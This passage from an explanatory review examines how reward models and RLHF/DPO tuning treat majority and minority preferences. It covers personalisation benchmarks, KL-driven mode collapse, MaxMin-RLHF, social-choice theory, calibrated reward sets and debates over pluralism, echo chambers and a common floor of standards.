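RMGAP covers only style, and language models wrote both the answers and the prompts that determine which answer is right. People may dispute which answer is right in some of the 30% of pairs that the best model got wrong.

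### Knowing the preference and applying it

The clearest evidence that knowledge is the bottleneck comes from a study of individuals rather than communities. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,830 questions from real users, each with a list of points the user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and another that deliberately avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy and relevance, but on covering the user's points, the first kind averaged almost 5 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

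In the main test, the models chose between the two answers without any information about the user. The last row of the table shows Gemini 3 Flash's result when it also received the user's history and the list.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the list | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

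The first three rows can't measure how well a model adapts to someone, because the model has nothing to adapt to. Those scores exceed 50% because most people share some of the users' wishes and the rejected answers were slightly less helpful in general. When given the list, Gemini made almost no mistakes. The test was easy, since Gemini had written both answers from the same list, but it shows that a model can apply an unfamiliar preference once someone states it precisely.

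Inferring the preference from a person's history is harder. When Ma and colleagues put up to ten of the user's past questions into the prompt, reward models became less accurate. When a separately trained model turned the history into a list of likely preferences, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level. In CommunityBench, by contrast, raw conversations worked better than summaries. The models tested there were chatbots, which have had more training on long background material than most reward models.

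A higher score on this benchmark doesn't guarantee better answers. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to choose among 16 answers from a small language model, and then to tune that model. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 in the first test and 0.37 in the second. With only six models, even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance, though they present this as an improvement over earlier benchmarks. The least accurate reward model produced the second-best answers in both tests.

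### What is known about late-2026 models

None of these tests includes a chatbot released in the second half of 2026, so the 40% on CommunityBench and the 58% on PluRule describe older systems. *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It tested how well seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, predicted which sentences readers would highlight on a page. None of them beat July's best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, by the preset margin of 0.02 in average precision. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a gain of 0.016.

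Models may therefore be improving more slowly at predicting what a crowd will like than at other tasks. But three months is a short interval. The study also treats readers as one crowd, so it can't show whether newer models are better at distinguishing one community's taste from another's.

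## What tuning does to a majority preference

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks answers, but users see only what the tuned policy writes. When one answer has a moderately higher reward than the others, tuning can make the policy almost always write that answer.

### From 69% to 3,000 to 1

Write π_ref for the reference policy, the model before tuning. If the policy could take any form, the best trade-off between the reward and the KL penalty, weighted by β, would be

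π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Tuning thus multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same solution. For two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, the odds after tuning are e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards.

In the invented example, community A supplies 70% of the labels and B supplies 30%, and the pooled model scores answer 1 higher by 0.80 points.

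| β | Odds of answer 1 | How often the policy writes answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 5 to 1 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 55 to 1 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 3,000 to 1 | 0.03% |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the 69–31 split in the pooled labels. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, answer 2, which B prefers, nearly disappears. Even if the reference policy wrote answer 2 nine times in ten, the odds after tuning at β = 0.1 would still be about 330 to 1 for answer 1.

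Tuning magnifies errors in the reward in the same way, and Halpern and colleagues warn that this can happen even to mistakes that look minor in the reward model. Suppose people are evenly split between two answers, but the reward model scores one 0.2 points higher, which implies a 55% preference. At β = 0.1, the policy gives that answer 88% of the time. The mix of training data matters as much. If A supplied half the labels in the example, answer 1 would appear 88% of the time, and if A supplied 36%, it would appear 13% of the time.

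This concentration can happen even when training works as intended. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and Guo, 2026) shows that with a weak penalty the optimal policy itself tends to concentrate on a few answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer the reference policy could write keeps some probability, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse, but a probability of one in 3,000 is enough to satisfy it. In practice, long training can leave a model repeating near-identical high-reward sentences, and *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) reports stopping training early to avoid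 this.

Other remedies change the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, so the policy learns to write answers in proportion to their rewards. If those rewards were Bradley–Terry strengths, the policy would keep the 69–31 split. GX-Chen and colleagues report that their own correction improved diversity and performance.

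But keeping the split has a drawback. The table shows how often a reader would prefer the policy's answer to the alternative, again assuming that a fifth of prompts are contested and that on the rest both communities prefer the same answer with probability 0.9.

| | A, contested prompts | B, contested prompts | A, all prompts | B, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 65% | 39% | 79% | 73% |
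| β = 0.1 | 90% | 20% | 90% | 76% |

The sharper policy satisfies more readers overall in both communities, because on prompts where the communities agree, it stops writing the answer that 90% of readers like less. But on the contested prompts, the share of satisfied readers in B falls by half.

### Why one reward must fail someone

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower bound on how much a group loses when a developer tunes one policy on one pooled reward. They call this an impossibility result. The loss, or alignment gap, compares a policy tuned for that group alone with the shared policy. The group's own reward, minus the usual KL penalty, judges both. For a group that supplies a share η of the labels, the theorem states

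alignment gap ≥ C · ε(1 − η) / β²,

where C is a constant that depends on the model and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences, which on a single pair is just the difference between their probabilities of choosing answer 1.

For A and B on the contested pair, ε is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. This makes ε(1 − η) equal to 0.49 for B and 0.21 for A, which are also the distances between the pooled probability of 0.69 and each community's own. The guaranteed loss is therefore larger for small groups and for unusual ones, and it grows as β shrinks. (The proof sketch squares the difference between the pooled and group rewards, so one would expect ε(1 − η) to appear squared as well. That would make the bound smaller but leave it above zero.)

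The theorem assumes that each group's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features of limited size, and that data are unlimited. With three or more groups, ε is positive only for a group that is the furthest from some other group, so the bound doesn't cover a group with middling views. "Impossibility" is also a strong word, since the loss could be tiny. The result applies only to a reward that ignores who is asking, so a model conditioned on the asker can avoid this limit.

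### Tuning for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues instead first learn several reward models, grouping people by their labels much as the clustering method PREC does. A developer using Reddit data could skip the clustering and treat each subreddit as a group.

The second stage tunes one policy for all the groups. At each round, the algorithm works out which group's reward is currently lowest and updates the policy to raise it. The aim is to maximise the minimum,

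max over π of min over groups u of (average reward for u − β · KL),

which follows the egalitarian principle that a society should do as well as possible by its worst-off members.

This minimum depends on where zero falls on each group's scale, which preference labels don't fix. Adding 100 to all of A's scores would leave A's predicted choices unchanged but make B the worst-off group whatever the policy wrote. In the invented example, the two answers' scores differ by 2.20 points for A and by 1.39 in the other direction for B. If each community's less preferred answer scores zero, the best max–min policy at β = 0.1 writes answer 1 in 39% of responses. That share rises to 61% if each community's favourite scores zero, and is 50% if each community's scores average zero. All three policies are far more balanced than 3,000 to 1, but the developer's choice of zero determines which community does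 better.

### What the MaxMin experiments found

The experiments date from 2024 and used models that were small even then. In the first, 80% of simulated users preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones, so a single review could satisfy both groups. GPT-2 tuned on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but ignored length, while max–min tuning produced reviews that were both positive and short.

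The larger experiment used Tulu 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 played users from two groups with different preferences. The researchers varied the ratio of majority to minority users and trained a single reward model on each mix. The last column below shows overall accuracy, recalculated with each group weighted by its share of users.

| Ratio | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Reported total | Weighted total |
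|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

Accuracy for the minority falls below chance once the majority is twice as large. The reported total also falls, because it weights both groups equally. If a developer's test set had the same mix as the training data, the results would be those in the last column, where the 10:1 model scores slightly higher than the balanced one.

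The researchers then tuned policies on these rewards for three pairs of groups. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 50 prompts with those of the untuned Tulu 2, judging them by each group's preferences. The table shows the win rates averaged over the three pairs.

| Tuning | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Max–min | 56.6% | 57.2% |

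When the groups were unequal in size, the single-reward policies lost to the untuned model by the minority's standards in eight of nine cases. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so only the broad pattern is reliable. Even the 12-point difference between the minority's win rates in the last two rows has a margin of about 11 points.

The minority's gains from max–min tuning apparently left the majority no worse off. This would be impossible if the two groups disagreed about everything, because any gain for one would be a loss for the other. If they had opposite preferences on every pair, a policy's win rates with the two groups would sum to 100%, but the max–min policies' rates sum to between 110% and 118%. Much of the improvement therefore came from answers that both groups liked better.

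### When the minority is very small

Later work found that max–min tuning works poorly for the groups it is meant to protect when they are small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before it did nearly as well as the majority. This is because each group's reward model learns only from that group's labels, so a small group gets an unreliable reward, which tuning then pushes the policy to maximise.

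Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, trains one shared layer on everyone's labels and fits only a few weights per group, much as PAL does with its prototypes. They tested it on film reviews and school maths problems. In the maths test, the majority mostly wanted brief solutions and the minority mostly wanted long, step-by-step ones, while both gave some weight to correctness. The scores below measure how well the tuned policy's answers matched the minority's preferences.

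| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helps most when the minority is small. On mathematics, the original method does better once the minority reaches 15%, perhaps because a shared layer limits how much the groups can differ. Both methods score well below a policy tuned on the true rewards, which scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

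The 20% threshold shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because in Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the error in a group's reward depends on how many labels the group supplied, not on its share of the total. A 1% minority in a dataset of 10 million pairs would still have 100,000 pairs. r/AskHistorians, with 3,264 training pairs in SHP, falls short in both number and share.

### Whose ratings, and what happens to disagreement

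The MaxMin and SharedRep experiments used simulated preferences. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) used real ones from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings on a five-point scale. People who rated the same response disagreed in about 85% of cases.

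Some of the disagreement followed group lines. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants 44% higher than white participants. (These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe changes in the odds of a higher rating.)

The researchers then used DPO to tune seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models tuned on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those tuned on Black participants'.

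In all three comparisons, the model tuned on ratings from the group that judged the original responses more harshly scored higher, possibly because harsher raters give DPO more examples of what to avoid. The experiment shows that the source of the feedback changes a model's behaviour. Whether each group would prefer the model tuned on its own ratings remains untested, because one AI judge scored all the models and no participants compared them.

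How the researchers processed the ratings mattered more than who supplied them. The next table shows how much toxicity changed, relative to the untuned models, under five ways of handling disagreement.

| Training data | Change in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −24.2 |
| Average rating for each response | −22.9 |
| Majority rating | −15.8 |
| One rater's rating | −14.6 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −3.9 |

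Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote. Part of that advantage may come from more data, since 5,475 toxicity ratings covered only 1,761 responses. Raters were unanimous on only about 260 of those responses, which could explain the weak result in the last row. Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both reduce each response to one rating. Averaging still did better by 7 points, and it keeps some trace of the minority's ratings, which a majority vote discards.

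The rating scale had a smaller effect. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, three-point ratings by 22.5 and yes-or-no ratings by 19.8. The yes-or-no version also dropped neutral ratings, so it had less data. Combining goals weakened the results more. Tuning for toxicity and emotional awareness together shrank the reduction in toxicity from 24.3 points to 15.9, and emotional awareness improved no more than it did with either goal alone.

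### Better rankings without better text

Even an accurate reward model for the right group may fail to change what a system writes. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested this with reward models for individual users. Tuning a separate language model for each user takes a lot of compute, so they used reward-guided decoding, which leaves the model unchanged. At each step, the system takes the most likely next tokens, scores each with the user's reward model, adds a multiple of that score to the token's log probability, and picks the token with the highest total.

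They measured success at three stages. Reward accuracy is pairwise accuracy. Policy accuracy is the share of the same pairs that the combined decoding score ranks correctly. The third stage compares the generated text with something the user wrote. For this they built Pref-LaMP, which tests whether a system can generate a researcher's own title for a paper from its abstract.

On the simulated preferences for long or short summaries, the rank correlation between reward accuracy and policy accuracy was only 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. The method MPU had a reward accuracy of 77% but a policy accuracy of 50–55%, worse than the unguided model's 62–65%. LoRE had a reward accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%.

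With only eight methods, a rank correlation below about 0.64 could plausibly be due to chance, so these correlations can't rule out a moderate relationship. Choosing a method by reward accuracy would have worked here, because LoRE led on both measures among the methods that can guide decoding. It would have failed on the real preferences in PRISM, where a pooled reward model had the highest reward accuracy, at 78%, but a personalised method called VPL guided decoding better with a reward accuracy of 68%.

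On PRISM, all seven personalised methods scored lower than the pooled model, between 53% and 74%, when they had about 15 preference pairs from each new user. With so few labels, the variance of a personal model can easily outweigh the bias of a pooled one.

The generated titles provide the stronger evidence. Methods whose reward accuracies differed by 20 points produced titles that overlapped about equally with the researchers' own. Across methods, higher reward accuracy went with slightly lower overlap (correlations of −0.11 to −0.15). Yet when each reward model was used to score its own guided output against unguided text, the pooled model scored its own output higher in 99.9% of cases, so a developer who checked only the reward would have concluded that guidance worked almost perfectly.

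For models with at least 3 billion parameters, showing the language model a few examples of the user's preferences in the prompt worked better than every reward-guided method. At 7 billion parameters, the lead was about three points of word overlap. This approach suits titles because the examples include titles by the same researcher, and the model can imitate their wording.

Rezk and colleagues tested guided decoding rather than tuning, which limits what their results imply for RLHF. Guided decoding uses reward models to score unfinished answers, but most reward models learn to score complete ones. Ma and colleagues did test tuning, and found that accuracy on their benchmark predicted the quality of the resulting answers better than accuracy on earlier benchmarks did. How well accuracy predicts answer quality therefore also depends on the choice of test pairs.

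### What a community's accuracy predicts

Accuracy is most informative when it is very low. If a reward model gets 42% of a community's pairs right, tuning will probably push the policy away from what that community wants, as it did for the minorities in the MaxMin experiments. A pooled model's accuracy on contested pairs is therefore a useful warning if the developer reports it separately from accuracy on the uncontested pairs, which are much more numerous.

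High accuracy isn't enough to predict how a policy will treat a minority, partly because accuracy doesn't measure the size of the reward gap. If one reward model puts answer 1 ahead by 0.80 points and another puts it ahead by 0.08, they have the same accuracy on that pair. At β = 0.1, the first produces odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favor of answer 1, and the second about 2 to 1. A developer also needs to know the gaps and the value of β.

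The test pairs also have to resemble what the policy will write. In the invented example, the sharp policy satisfies B's readers 76% of the time, which is exactly the pooled model's accuracy on B's pairs, because the policy can choose only between the two answers in each test pair. A real policy can write answers that nobody in the community would have posted. Reddit test pairs contain few such answers, so a reward model can score well on those pairs without learning to reject answers of this kind. This may be why the subreddit's name made more difference to ComPO's answers than to reward accuracy.

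## Majority preference or several sets of values

A developer could know exactly how well a system serves each community and still have to decide which community it should serve. In ComPO's r/Conservative example, a user wanted accurate news sources, and one model listed CNN and the *Guardian* while the other listed *National Review* and Fox News. Suppose the invented community A mostly prefers the first list and B the second. The developer can't use pairwise accuracy to decide which list the system should write, because calculating it requires first choosing whose votes count as correct.

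### Five possible targets

The simplest target is the majority of all votes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes majority rule as the default way to settle disagreements. Many people think it gives even the losers a reason to accept the result, particularly when people vote on many issues and everyone can expect to win some of them. B can't expect to win any if A outvotes it on every contested pair.

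A developer who aims for the highest average reward counts how much people gain or lose, as utilitarians recommend, and not just how many people are on each side. Max–min tuning protects whichever group is worst off. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, give a formula that covers both aims and everything in between. If n people each get utility uᵢ from an answer, the answer's value is

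w = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

With α at 0, this is the ordinary average. As α rises, low utilities count for more, until only the worst-off person matters. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean replaces it. Suppose seven members of A and three of B judge the two lists and a third, mixed list.

| Answer | Utility for A | Utility for B | α = 0 | α = 1 | α → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
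| A's list | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 1 |
| B's list | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Mixed list | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A's list has the higher average, but the mixed list scores higher once α reaches about 0.4. Experiments can't determine the right α, because it reflects how much inequality the developer will accept.

Votes don't supply these utilities either, because pooled labels look the same whether people are indifferent or divided. Halpern and colleagues report in their survey of social choice that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to recover the mix of preferences and optimise any of these targets. Reddit's vote totals are anonymous, so they can't be used to link even two comparisons to the same person.

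The developer could also follow each community's own norm. Coyne thinks this makes sense for questions such as whether a joke is offensive, where the community's beliefs are the standard. The remaining option is to represent the full range of views. Sorensen and colleagues defend it partly because many societies value pluralism for its own sake and partly because exposure to different ideas improves deliberation.

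### Three kinds of pluralism, one question

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a model to be pluralistic, and each would answer the news question differently.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population agrees with it. On the news question, the model would name outlets that each side trusts and explain why the other side doesn't. This risks false balance, because the user asked about accuracy and treating a careful outlet and a careless one as equals would mislead them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that language models were bad at this in 2024. An earlier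 system, Modular Pluralism, combined the outputs of several community models with a separate summarising model. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to produce pluralistic answers by itself.

A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the developer or user specifies, as ComPO does when it receives a subreddit's name. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that such a model should be judged by whether its answer faithfully represents that perspective, not simply by whether the output changes. ComPO's random-name experiment mostly tested whether the output changed. Steering can also "flatten" a group, as Sorensen and colleagues put it. For example, a model told "r/Conservative" might recommend Fox News to a member who reads the *Financial Times*.

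A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population would. In the invented example, a policy tuned at β = 1 does this, giving A's list 69% of the time and B's 31%. This is useful for simulating a survey but is an odd way to give advice. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that no user sees the whole spread of outputs. Someone who asks once gets one list, with no hint that the next person may get the other. A model that matches the population perfectly could also abandon its answer as soon as a user objects.

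These aims can conflict. If 3% of people hold a view, a distributional model expresses it in 3% of its answers, while an Overton model includes it in every answer or in none, depending on the threshold for "reasonable".

Ordinary tuning appears to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of answers that models and people in the United States gave to opinion questions, where 0 means the distributions match. Tuning raised the distance from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The models are old, but the result is consistent with the effect of a small β on a 69–31 split.

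### Arrow's theorem and the choice of voting rule

Any system that gives everyone the same answer has to combine their preferences somehow. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can always meet four conditions:

- the collective ranking is consistent, so if it puts 1 above 2 and 2 above 3, it puts 1 above 3;
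- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking;
- the order of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
- no single person's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting on each pair can violate the first condition. If three equally large communities rank three answers 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, then two thirds of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1.

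Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses Arrow's theorem to argue that no way of combining preferences is value-neutral. She treats the theorem as motivation rather than proof, because it applies to rankings of separate options, whereas a reward model learns continuous scores from choice probabilities.

Checking which condition a given training method breaks is more informative. A reward model's scores are always consistent, since numbers can't form a cycle. Standard training ranks answers by Borda count, which breaks the third condition, so adding more copies of one answer could reverse the order of two others. A model with too few adjustable features can also break the second condition.

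A policy can also choose at random, an option that Arrow's theorem doesn't cover. Halpern and colleagues describe the maximal lottery, a mix of answers that no other mix beats in a majority vote on average. In the three-way cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. If each person supplies one comparison, training towards this lottery gives the best possible worst-case guarantee for average reward. But if one answer beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always picks it, so it doesn't protect a minority that loses every vote. A's list beats B's with 69% of the votes, so B would again get nothing.

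*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) shows how much the voting rule can matter. Freedman simulated juries of 30 people with moral outlooks typical of the sixteenth, twentieth or twenty-first century, plus a mixed jury drawn from all three. Each juror was a set of six weights on concerns such as care, authority and purity, and Freedman chose the typical weights for each century by hand. The juries ranked ten answers to each of three questions, on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman then used four voting rules to pick winners: Borda count; Copeland's rule; plurality, which counts first choices; and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices.

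All four rules picked the same answer in seven of the nine cases with a single-century jury, but in only one of three with the mixed jury. On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant-runoff picked the sixteenth century's favourite for the mixed jury, while Borda and Copeland picked the twentieth century's. The sixteenth-century jurors agreed closely, so many of them ranked the same answer first, but the twentieth-century answer was probably acceptable to more people.

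Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when jurors are diverse. Three questions are too few to establish this, and some of her results don't fit it. The twentieth-century jurors' rankings were almost uncorrelated (about 0.08), yet all four rules gave the same result on every question. Among the single-century juries, the rules gave different results only twice, both times for the twenty-first-century jury, whose rankings were more correlated (0.4 to 0.5). The experiment shows that a developer can change the outcome by changing the rule, but not how often this would happen with real people.

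She used instant-runoff as her main rule because near-duplicate answers don't affect it. This matters on Reddit, where five people may post almost the same reply. Halpern and colleagues report that near-duplicates do affect standard reward training, and that giving less weight to answers with many near-copies can fix this.

### A set of rewards that splits as people do

Halpern and colleagues proposed another approach in their 2025 paper on pairwise calibration. The developer trains several reward models and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer answer 1 equals the share of people who do. In practice the match is approximate, so they measure the average of

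(share of models − share of people)²

and call the set ε-calibrated if this is at most ε.

On the news question, one model with weight 0.69 could prefer A's list and another with weight 0.31 could prefer B's. An ordinary pooled model also predicts 69% for A's list, so it forecasts this pair equally well. But tuning at β = 0.1 turns the pooled model's modest lead for A's list into odds of 3,000 to 1. With a calibrated set, the developer tunes a separate policy on each reward, so one policy still favors B's list. The developer can then show users all the policies' answers, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random according to the weights. These options correspond to the three kinds of pluralism.

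The number of models needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, so halving the typical error takes up to four times as many models. It doesn't depend on the number of people. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable even for a single prompt, unless P = NP, so Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time and train each new one on the error that remains. They tested sets of up to eight models on four datasets, including one of Reddit summaries. Two to four models were enough to beat any single model that always picks one side. This comparison is lenient because it treats a single model's prediction as either 0% or 100%. An ordinary reward model's predicted probability could do much better.

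They also worry that a set might include extreme views, and prove that a developer can remove outliers without losing much calibration. The guarantee is weak unless calibration is already very good. For example, if ε is 0.01 and even the best reward model contradicts 16% of people's choices, as in the Reddit summaries, the theorem guarantees that models contradicting more than 88% of choices carry at most half the weight. The theorem defines an outlier by its distance from the population, so a developer can't use this test to tell a dangerous view from a merely unpopular one.

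Calibration doesn't require group labels, so it can't show who is outvoted. Suppose two questions each split people 70–30. The same 30% might be outvoted both times, or 30% might be outvoted only on the first question, a different 30% only on the second, and the remaining 40% on neither. Both populations produce the same vote split on every pair, so a calibrated set could reflect either. Majority rule is easier to defend in the second case because nobody is outvoted twice.

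SHP can't supply the necessary shares, because it has only vote totals.

### The case for adapting

Gârbacea argues that a model trained on everyone's preferences serves an average user who may not exist. Few people are typical in every respect. If people split 60–40 on each of three independent preferences, only about 22% are in the majority on all three.

She calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps some people and hurts nobody, and cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. Her claim can hold for tone and length, since each reader sees only their own answer. But Rezk and colleagues found that a personal model with little data can do worse than a pooled one.

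Gârbacea is writing about adapting models to individuals. Adapting them to communities captures less variation but avoids some of the problems she acknowledges. Personal preference data can reveal someone's politics, health or sexual orientation, even if they never state it. A model that receives only a subreddit's name needs no personal profile, although a name such as r/TransSupport may be sensitive if a company stores it with a user's account. Accountability is also easier, because an auditor could test 187 community versions of a model but not a billion personal ones.

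### Echo chambers and outvoted members

An answer that lists only outlets r/Conservative already trusts may please its members but tell them nothing new. Gârbacea accepts that adapted models could create filter bubbles, and thinks these could be worse than those of recommender systems because a chatbot also analyses and summarises what people read. She replies that pooled models carry the opposite risk, citing research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

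Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of rewards small partly to avoid echo chambers. But two rewards are enough to create two echo chambers if every user always gets the one they agree with, so how the developer uses the set matters more than its size. Gârbacea proposes satisfying preferences while requiring a minimum of diversity, so the r/Conservative answer might have to include one reliable outlet that members wouldn't have picked. ComPO's judges only predicted upvotes, so we don't know how much any of this changes what a community's members believe.

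A subreddit's own reward model can also favor the majority within that subreddit, because it still pools its members' preferences. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that power and position shape a group's views, which a simple count of opinions doesn't capture. On Reddit, moderators and frequent voters have more influence than people who only read. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a community's moderation system could follow a jury chosen to give more say to under-represented members, who sometimes face extra harassment.

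Another option is to train on a representative panel. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* describes models trained only on data from PRISM participants chosen by lottery to meet demographic quotas. These models followed principles from a representative US panel better than models trained on data from all the participants. The advantage depended on the dataset and shrank where choosing a panel meant discarding a lot of good data. Reddit's votes are anonymous, so nobody can draw such a panel from them.

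### What a vote is evidence of

Coyne distinguishes three reasons to follow people's judgements. The judgements may extend the developer's own views to new cases, provide evidence about something, or carry authority because of who the people are. Authority requires a random or representative group and a developer who agrees to be bound by its judgements. Reddit votes meet neither condition, so it makes more sense to treat them as evidence.

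On factual questions, a majority vote can be strong evidence of the right answer. If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right and decide independently, the majority is right 98% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each voter's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 2% of the time. A majority is also weaker evidence when voters copy one another, because copied votes add little information.

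Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that misconceptions are common and that people approve of answers for the wrong reasons. People say they want accurate and honest answers, but in the moment they reward answers that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan would grade advice by its results wherever possible. For example, a reward model for r/AskBaking could learn from whether the next loaf rose rather than from how many readers liked the explanation. For the news question, a developer could check the outlets' records of corrections, but no outcome shows which political perspective is right.

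Before rating any answers, PRISM's participants described in two to five sentences how they wanted an AI to behave (*PRISM-X*, 2026). Researchers could therefore measure the gap between approval and considered judgement by comparing each person's ratings with that description. Reddit records only the vote, and voting for a reply or not removing it doesn't necessarily mean endorsing it.

### A common floor with local variation

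Some community norms harm people outside the community, such as children, who have no say in them. Kazeev and Phan cite a UNICEF estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A model that matched the world's distribution of views would recommend physical punishment about 30% of the time, and one adapted to a parenting forum where most members held this belief would recommend it nearly always.

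They propose a minimum standard that no community can override by voting. The model should aim to give advice that works while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that, it should adapt freely to each community's language, formality and conventions. It should also adapt on real trade-offs, such as growth against conservation, by presenting the range of reasonable views. On the news question, the model couldn't call an outlet with a poor record accurate, however many votes that would win, but it could choose among the accurate outlets to suit the forum.

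One objection is that such a floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each part of the floor has a test other than popularity. For example, accuracy can be checked against reality, and competence against results. The reply is convincing for accuracy and less so for competence, because someone has to choose which results count. They accept that this choice can be a value judgement.

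A bigger problem is that their floor may not exclude their own example. Physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. A model could describe the evidence of harm accurately, break no law and still help a parent who wants to use physical punishment. The floor needs a principle about harming others to rule this out. Gârbacea's version has one, since she would let style vary but keep behaviour that affects third parties the same for everyone. Sorensen and colleagues also allow for safety limits imposed from above. All three positions include a floor, and the remaining disagreement is over where it lies and who sets it.

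Coyne proposes splitting a judgement into separate questions and collecting labels differently for each. Experts or fact-checkers could label an answer's accuracy for everyone, while each community voted on the answer's tone. The developer would still have to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to tone, and Coyne acknowledges that his approach doesn't settle this.

### Facts, values and taking turns

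More evidence could settle several of these disputes. Researchers could measure how often communities disagree and test whether a forum would upvote an answer that presents both sides. They could also study whether people read less widely after a year of using an adapted model, and whether people's votes match what they say they want after reflection.

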